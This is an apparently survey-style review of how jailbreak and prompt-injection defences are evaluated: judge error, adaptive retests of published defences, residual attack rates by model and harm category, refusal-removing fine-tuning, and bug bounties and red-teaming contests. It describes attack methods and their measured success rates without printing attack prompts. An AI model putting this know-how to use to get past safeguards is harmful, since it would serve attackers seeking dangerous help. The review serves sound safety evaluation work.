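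Repeated requests also distort the results. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular list, asked for instructions for making a bomb. A model that failed only on bomb-making would fail on nearly 5% of the list, while one that failed only on a topic that appears once would fail on 0.2%.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

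The simplest judge is a program that uses refusal as its test of safety. It searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack.

Souly and colleagues showed that attack success rates can count answers that are useless to the attacker. One paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In another of their examples, a model enthusiastically agreed to help with a harmful request, but only broke the user's question into pieces and repeated it. Two existing automated judges scored this answer as fully jailbroken, even though it told the attacker nothing new.

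Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal a score of zero. Otherwise, it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and averages them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, taking the median of five people's ratings for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Even so, when the researchers picked the most effective of 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average StrongREJECT score was at least 0.95 on all three models they tested. But most of the individual jailbreaks did far worse than their inventors had reported. The researchers thought this was partly because jailbreaks make a model less capable (discussed in the next section).

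Nguyen and colleagues ran into the same problem with translation two years later. They translated requests into languages with little training data, sent them to three small open-weight models, and translated the answers back into English. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%. An AI judge following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%. Of 50 final answers from one model, 31 translated the request instead of answering it.

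Counting refusals can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a safe partial answer is not a refusal but may be exactly what the developer wanted. A partial refusal can also be harmful. In SecureBio's test, a judge that checked only whether the DNA sequence was dangerous would have missed the help with evasion.

Usefulness to the attacker is a better criterion for bomb-making or hacking, where the instructions have to work, but it doesn't suit every kind of harm. A threatening letter, for example, is harmful once the model has written it. StrongREJECT can't determine whether instructions for a weapon would work, because it rates how convincing an answer is, and wrong instructions can be very convincing. For the most dangerous subjects, only an expert can tell them from instructions that work.

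### When the judge is wrong

Even with a clear criterion, judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens to the reported rate on average, when each request gets one try:

reported rate = (share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 1% across 10,000 answers, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags 100 harmful answers and 495 safe ones, so the reported rate is 5.95%, and about five out of six reported successes are false. If the developer then cuts the true rate to 0.1%, the reported rate only drops to 5.1%, so a tenfold improvement appears as a drop of less than one percentage point. With a true rate of 80%, the reported rate would be 81%. Judge error therefore matters most for well-defended systems, where people most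 need an accurate figure.

A judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it misses more real successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. They also cite a real test in which the choice of judge changed which of two models looked safer. Judging by fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI judge gave 64% and 36%. They recommend that researchers report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack, which few do.

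Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested the accuracy of six commonly used judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The first set had 400 answers from four models, including refusals, each labelled by three people. The second had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with no refusals, and 73 of them were real successes. Five of the six judges need a general-purpose AI model to do the grading, and Mu used the same one for all five so that the results would reflect the grading methods.

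JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. A judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used set of tests, gives a single overall verdict and did less well. It agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, compared with 78% for calling every attack a failure.

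More than a third of the successes that JailbreakBench's judge reported on that set were false. Mu's figures imply about 30 false successes and 18 missed ones, so the judge would have reported a success rate of 26% when the true rate was 22%. The two rates were close because the errors partly cancelled, and there is no reason to expect the same with another model or attack.

Both sets were in English, and each came from researchers who had also built one of the six judges. The JADES team made the first set, so JADES's lead on the second set, which a rival team made, is better evidence.

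*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges do only slightly better than chance on attacked models. The researchers used 6,642 human labels to check four judges on answers from four open-weight models. HarmBench's judge had agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set, but here its accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's answers to plain requests, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

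This is partly because of how the researchers chose the answers. People labelled only those that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left the confusing cases. Even so, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts are clear.) But Mu's second set also had no refusals, and the judges still did reasonably well on it, so selection isn't the only cause. The answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* came from different models under different attacks, some of which produce garbled text. A judge's accuracy on one set of answers is apparently a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

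Judge errors add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, with independent errors, will report at least one success on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an apparent real case. One attack in the paper makes up to 10,000 random alterations to a request and keeps whatever the judge scores highest. This attack had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

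Using several judges helps, up to a point. Franco first had a single AI scorer flag apparent successes, then had five AI models from different companies judge them, and counted only those that at least four called harmful. The five disagreed widely. The most lenient called 20.0% of the same 6,840 answers harmful, and the strictest called 66.5% harmful. For one attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the original scorer had flagged roughly half of 4,346 attempts, and the panel confirmed 7.7%.

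No single discount could have corrected the original figures, because the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes, depending on the model and the attack. Some of that variation may come from Franco changing the model that wrote the attacks, and the scorer for one type of attack, between rounds of testing. The panel also saw only flagged answers, so it could throw out false successes but not recover real ones that the scorer had missed. Even four votes out of five don't prove that an answer is harmful, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

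### Single answers and whole conversations

A judge can grade each answer separately or the conversation as a whole. If one of the ten answers in a conversation is harmful, the failure rate for that conversation is 10% by the first method and 100% by the second.

Conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If every answer has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, about 18% of ten-answer conversations will contain a harmful one, even though the last answer is no more likely to be harmful than the first. So a higher failure rate for conversations isn't by itself evidence that persistence makes a model more likely to give a harmful answer.

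There is other evidence that the risk per answer rises in longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that three open-weight models usually responded safely on the first turn, but that the share of safe responses dropped as low as 15% in longer conversations. If the risk per answer were constant, that share would have stayed level. However, the test covered only two harmful goals. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), researchers either stated a harmful objective in one request or had a simulated user work towards it over several turns, adapting to the model's replies. All three models they tested gave much more harmful output in the multi-turn conversations than in response to single requests.

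Graders also have to decide how to score an unsafe answer that the model later corrects. Suppose a chatbot says that two cleaning products are safe to mix, then takes it back three answers later. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations that include images, counts this as a failure, because a correction does not erase unsafe guidance. Its judge does take into account the information the model had when it answered, so a reasonable answer is not marked unsafe because of evidence that appears later.

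*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) instead has the judge read the whole conversation but grade one response, and a response that corrects earlier dangerous advice counts as harmless. This is a sensible test of whether a model can recover from a mistake, and for an honest user a quick correction may prevent the harm. But it measures misuse poorly, because an attacker who has the dangerous answer can ignore the correction. On the paper's scale of −3 to 3, a bare refusal gets 0, and only responses that explain the danger or guide the user away from it score higher. An answer that looks innocent alone but conveys something harmful in context gets −2.

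Whether a test uses single questions or conversations can change which model ranks first. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a fairly strong correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on the two kinds of test, but the model that ranked sixth on single questions ranked first on conversations, and the one that ranked third dropped to eighth.

Anthropic reports results for single harmful requests and for conversations separately. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. A combined rate could have hidden the decline on single requests. Even separate rates leave out some differences between models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in conversations overall, but that its responses in some harm-reduction contexts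 tended to be longer and more detailed than was desirable.

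## Laboratory tests of published defences

An attack success rate also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that worked on an earlier model. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence, tries an attack, looks at the result and adjusts. People who invent defences have mostly used static tests, and their results have often been far too optimistic.

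### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several automated attacks and an online contest with more than 500 people, choosing for each defence the method that looked most promising. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new rates were above 90% for most of the defences.

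One of the 12 defences, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text in a prompt and tells the model to concentrate on it. As few as 1% of a standard list of attacks got past it, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks did. MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of attacks, and adaptive attacks raised the success rate against it from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four separate classifiers more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. MELON relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Attacks beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

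The static tests misled people because the attacks on the lists were already public. A developer can train a defence on those attacks, or tune it until they fail, without making it any better at stopping new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public lists were often among the easiest to break. Some developers had also run automated attacks, but usually generic ones not adapted to the defence. A small adjustment can be enough to break a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate test of Circuit Breakers, another of the 12, in which Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and succeeded every time.

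Computer vision researchers had already learned this lesson. More than a decade ago, they discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Leading conferences published many defences, which other researchers regularly broke with variations on simple, known attacks. Training a model on a fixed collection of adversarial examples didn't help for long. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training helped more, but protected only against the types of attack used.

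Algorithms that needed little compute could break most image classifiers' defences better than any person could, whereas automated attacks on language models were slow and unreliable. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. This comparison slightly favours the humans, because a scenario counted against the defence if any contestant succeeded. The human advantage may not have lasted. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 attacks collected from a human contest had almost stopped working on some of the newest models, but capable automated attackers still succeeded.

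Nasr and colleagues say they did not try to measure how hard each defence is to break. They allowed the attacker a large amount of computing power, reasoning that a defence isn't really secure if it can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware. Their search also used the classifiers' confidence scores, which an ordinary user wouldn't see. They followed each original paper's test where they could, so the rates of 71% and 96% don't show that one defence is better than the other. They tested only two of the 12 defences, Circuit Breakers and RPO, against jailbreaks. The rest of the evidence concerns prompt injection.

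The original researchers' numbers may still be correct. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), another adaptive retest of published defences, describes its results as the outcome of a harder test, not a correction. The mistake was to assume that a defence that resisted a list of known attacks would also resist attackers who adapt to it.

### Defences that survived

Some defences have held up in adaptive tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. The researchers tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

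Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a program that runs outside the model and enforces rules about which actions the model may take. Progent cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they tried only one template for that attack, on one small model, and call the result one data point.

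These successes probably won't carry over to jailbreaks. A program can check whether an answer contains a known password or whether an action is on a permitted list, but a dangerous explanation has no fixed wording to check for, so developers have to use a classifier, which can make mistakes. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews several comparisons of jailbreak defences and reports that none found a defence that was best against everything.

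### What still works on leading models

Developers of leading commercial models have had years to train them against published attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an Italian study, tested how much this has helped. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to attack three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved. The study counts an attack as successful only if at least four of its five judges agree.

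| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many versions of a prompt | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |

(The rewriting figures cover only some of the subjects, and not the same ones for both models.)

Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play, now rarely work. Franco made 46,956 such attempts on each of two models and got 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Adaptive attackers, which react to the model's answers, still do much better in 2026, and when they succeed, they usually need only one or two steps. Their success rates are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reported against most of the 12 defences they tested. The two studies used different requests, attackers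 and budgets, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

Newer models were not always safer. On the two types of attack that all three models faced, the combined success rate fell from 5.8% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the rise. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are needed to count an attack as successful. If two are enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 does best at every threshold, yet it was suspended over a bypass, which a later section covers.

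The three models had different weaknesses. On the same two types of attack, Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of attempts about developing software exploits. Neither Fable model failed on any exploit attempt. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Child safety was Opus 4.8's weakest broad category, at 10.8%, against about 5% for each Fable model. All three did fairly well on privacy and intellectual property.

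A developer who replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.1 would therefore get better protection against hacking requests and worse protection against manipulation. An overall rate does not show this difference, and it combines requests of very different seriousness, from trademark misuse to child exploitation.

Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the prompt search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and slightly more often on Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes largely from not replying. For persuasion, the differences remained, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%.

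This adjustment helps explain the results, but it's a poor way to estimate the risk of misuse. Each model replied to a different set of prompts, so the adjusted rates aren't directly comparable. An attacker who gets a blank reply has also failed, just like one who gets a refusal. Blank replies could be a serious nuisance to honest users, but a test made up of harmful requests can't detect that.

The tests also left out the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that surround a model in a real product. Franco expects these would lower the rates further.

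### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still get a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this without having to judge any dangerous instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly about maths and biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

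tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

They calculated the jailbroken accuracy only from questions that the model answered, so a refusal didn't count as a wrong answer.

Jailbreaks varied widely in how much they reduced a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of a set of school maths problems right. Under one jailbreak it got about 8% right, a relative drop of 91%, while others barely reduced its accuracy. A jailbreak's success at getting answers didn't predict the quality of those answers. There was no clear sign that larger models lost less accuracy, even at 405 billion parameters.

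In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

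The papers disagree about whether greater model ability reduces the tax, probably partly because they used different jailbreaks. Of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks, 19 encoded the question. Weaker models often couldn't decode it, which gave more capable models an advantage. The most damaging jailbreak in the earlier paper used an AI model to rewrite the request. If the rewriting garbles a maths problem, even a very capable model can't recover the original. That isn't the whole explanation, though, because another attack cut accuracy on hard maths problems by more than 40% even though the rewriting model had instructions to leave the essential information unchanged.

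The loss from a jailbreak also depends on the type of question. A model guessing at random will get a four-option question right a quarter of the time, but it will almost never get a maths problem right. Zhu and colleagues also found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals acted as an agent, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce the quality of help with a whole project more than the quality of answers to factual questions.

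Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the small loss of accuracy they cause matters less in practice. The exception was an automated attack that got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe. Their tests covered one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. But their conclusion is more credible because Anthropic would have benefited from the opposite one.

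### Undoing refusals with further training

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals without a jailbreak. Qi and colleagues did this to a small model with 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Extra safety training beforehand reduced both rates to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples then raised them to between 60% and 86%.

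This training was rather crude, and it also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. A lighter method, which limits how much the model can change, left that score almost unchanged, and Llama then answered only 2.4% of harmful requests. But when the lighter method used 5,000 examples, Llama answered 44.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that lighter training on only maths problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than harmful data did. A business that adapts a model to its own work should therefore retest the model's refusals.

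The damage is easy to repair. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers in Guo and colleagues' models back to zero. In one version of Llama, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The models could apparently still recognise harmful requests but no longer refused them, which fits the theory that refusal training mainly affects the opening words of an answer.

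An easy repair doesn't help against someone who wants to remove the refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, some accidental and some malicious. For every model, at least one kind produced very harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Five of the models had special defences against tampering or related attacks, but these defences largely failed. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found the same pattern as with jailbreak defences: inventors often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best result in other people's tests is several hundred steps.

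A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the main training run, so that the model has less of it to reveal if it stops refusing. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data appeared to resist more hostile fine-tuning than earlier researchers had tried. However, the inventors ran this test themselves, and such results have tended to be weaker when outsiders repeat them.

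### Attacks and attackers

A single working attack disproves a claim that a defence is robust, however much computing power it took to find. That is why Nasr and colleagues could refute so many papers even though their attacker was unrealistically strong.

Laboratory rates are much less useful for predicting how often people misuse a model, because they are rates per attack and most conversations aren't attacks. Franco warns that at millions of interactions a day, rates like those for the Claude models amount to a steady stream of harmful answers. But if 100 conversations in a million were attacks like Franco's, a success rate of 8% would mean eight harmful answers, not the 80,000 we would get by applying the rate to every conversation. The 100 is made up, and laboratory tests can't provide the real number because researchers decide how many attacks to run.

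## Public challenges and bug bounties

Developers also invite outsiders to attack their systems. They usually vet applicants for bug bounties on dangerous subjects, while public challenges are open to anyone and offer prizes to the most successful attackers. Both attract far more people than a laboratory could employ, and these people adapt their attacks to the system's responses. The organiser can also count attempts and estimate the hours people spent, which gives a rough measure of effort.

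### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described a system that Anthropic had built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked requests, and another checked answers as the model wrote them so that it could cut off a dangerous answer partway. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. An AI model then used the list to write many example questions and answers, some in the style of known jailbreaks.

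Anthropic tested a prototype in a private bug bounty run through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited actively took part. Participants got ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that made the model answer all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

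Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points through length.

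One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers, which is fair if the aim is to evaluate only the classifiers, but an attacker could use a failure in any part of the system.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation, but the bounty participants never attacked it. Anthropic tested it instead with machine-generated jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

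A public demonstration followed in February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge over a week. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

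Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but instant feedback matters less to an attacker who knows enough chemistry to judge the answers, and Anthropic's ability to respond helps only if it notices the problem in time. All four participants still got detailed answers to all eight questions. Someone without a universal jailbreak has to work harder for each new answer, but may still get it.

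### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that the first design could miss answers that looked harmless without the request, because it checked requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that checks the two together. A shallow check that uses very little compute monitors the model's activations as the model writes and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

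In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system needs about 1% extra computing. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% in the original paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own later implementation of the old design, which is much less impressive than the saving in computing.

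Four versions of the system went through bug bounties. Cunningham and colleagues count a bypass as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
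| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

Four techniques got past the first design on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each, but no technique got past the final version on all eight in an estimated 1,736 hours.

The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single bypass. If this version were as weak as the first design, testers would have found 3.7 bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Luck could therefore explain the whole improvement in the human tests. Anthropic had also changed the prizes and half of the questions by then. The bounty alone doesn't prove that the new system is stronger, though there are good engineering reasons to think so, and it did better on a fixed set of old jailbreaks.

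### The agent red-teaming competition

The biggest public contests have tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. The security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, for example by getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. AI models judged the entries, and government experts could hear appeals.

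*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the contest targeted. Attackers who talked to the agent directly, which is closer to an ordinary jailbreak, succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions, and those who used prompt injection succeeded in 27.1%.

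Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. Gray Swan collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One attempt was enough to cause a violation in 20% to 60% of the situations, depending on the model. For most models, ten attempts were enough in nearly all of the situations.

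*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a smaller follow-up competition limited to prompt injection, in which attackers usually also had to keep the user from noticing. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that attacks carried over from strong models to weak ones, but not the other way round. A developer therefore learns little from seeing its model resist attacks written for a weaker one.

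Contest success rates of a few percent are not directly comparable with the one high-risk bypass in 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's test, because the two defined success differently. A contestant needed only one violation in one situation, while Anthropic's testers needed a single technique that got answers to most of a set of questions on a narrow subject the classifiers were built to block. Contest rates also depend on where participants choose to focus their effort. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, which the organisers think may have inflated its rate.

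Gray Swan now repeats these contests with new situations and models because old attacks become outdated. The *Hazard Hunt* of November 2026 drew 4,508 people and 5.7 million attempts, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant.

### What finding nothing can prove

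Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on a system and find no universal jailbreak. If finds come at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

This drops to 5% when λT is about 3. With T at 1,000 hours, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 3 finds per 1,000 hours. At that upper limit, attackers who put in 100,000 hours would make about 300 finds.

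The same calculation for Anthropic's tests gives these upper limits:

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Upper limit per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Private bounty on the prototype | 4,720 | 0 | 63 |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | 128 |
| Final version of the successor | 1,736 | 0 | 173 |

(With one find, the 3 in the calculation becomes about 4.7.)

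The successor has a higher upper limit on its jailbreak rate than the system in the public demonstration, even though somebody broke the older one, because its testers spent less than half as many hours on it and can rule out less. The higher limit doesn't mean that the successor is weaker. The limits also aren't predictions, since the true rate could be far lower and several of the 300 finds could be the same jailbreak. But testers would have to spend 100,000 hours and find nothing to lower the limit to 3 per 100,000 hours.

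All of this assumes that testers and attackers are equally able. The 300 becomes 3,000 if attackers achieve ten times as much per hour as testers, and 30 if they achieve a tenth as much.

Testers vary a lot in ability. In the *Hazard Hunt*, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything, and Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version of Anthropic's system without finding a technique that made it answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote, however, that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

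Testers can have advantages too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers. Anthropic had given them unguarded models, details of the design and the classifiers' live scores, none of which an ordinary attacker would have. Bounty hunters usually get less, but Anthropic gives them free access to the model, and they don't have to worry about losing their accounts for trying.

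The formula also treats every hour as equally likely to produce a find. This is roughly right for the follow-up agent contest, where successes rose almost linearly with attempts, but it looks wrong for the public demonstration. All four successes there came in the last two of the seven days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each success were equally likely on any day. Some of that may be due to the prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, but people also learn as they go. Active participants in the private bounty spent about 26 hours each on average, while the one universal jailbreak of the second version in the table of bypasses took 100 hours. Hundreds of people who give up after a few days are therefore not equivalent to a few people who work for months, even if their total hours are the same.

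### Prizes, rules and secrecy

The results of a bounty depend on what it rewards. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a prize for one prompt that would get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and covered the model only in Codex Desktop. If nobody found such a prompt there, that would be weak evidence about the same model in another product with different safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI replaced these short programmes with a continuing private one and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

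Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty set a universal jailbreak as its goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nobody won the bounty outright, but Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes.

Sharma and colleagues justify the goal by noting that a weapon project has many steps. In their simple calculation, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is a good reason to care most about universal jailbreaks, but the calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and a real attacker may be able to fill the gaps from a textbook or another company's AI model. Someone who already has most of the skills may need only one answer.

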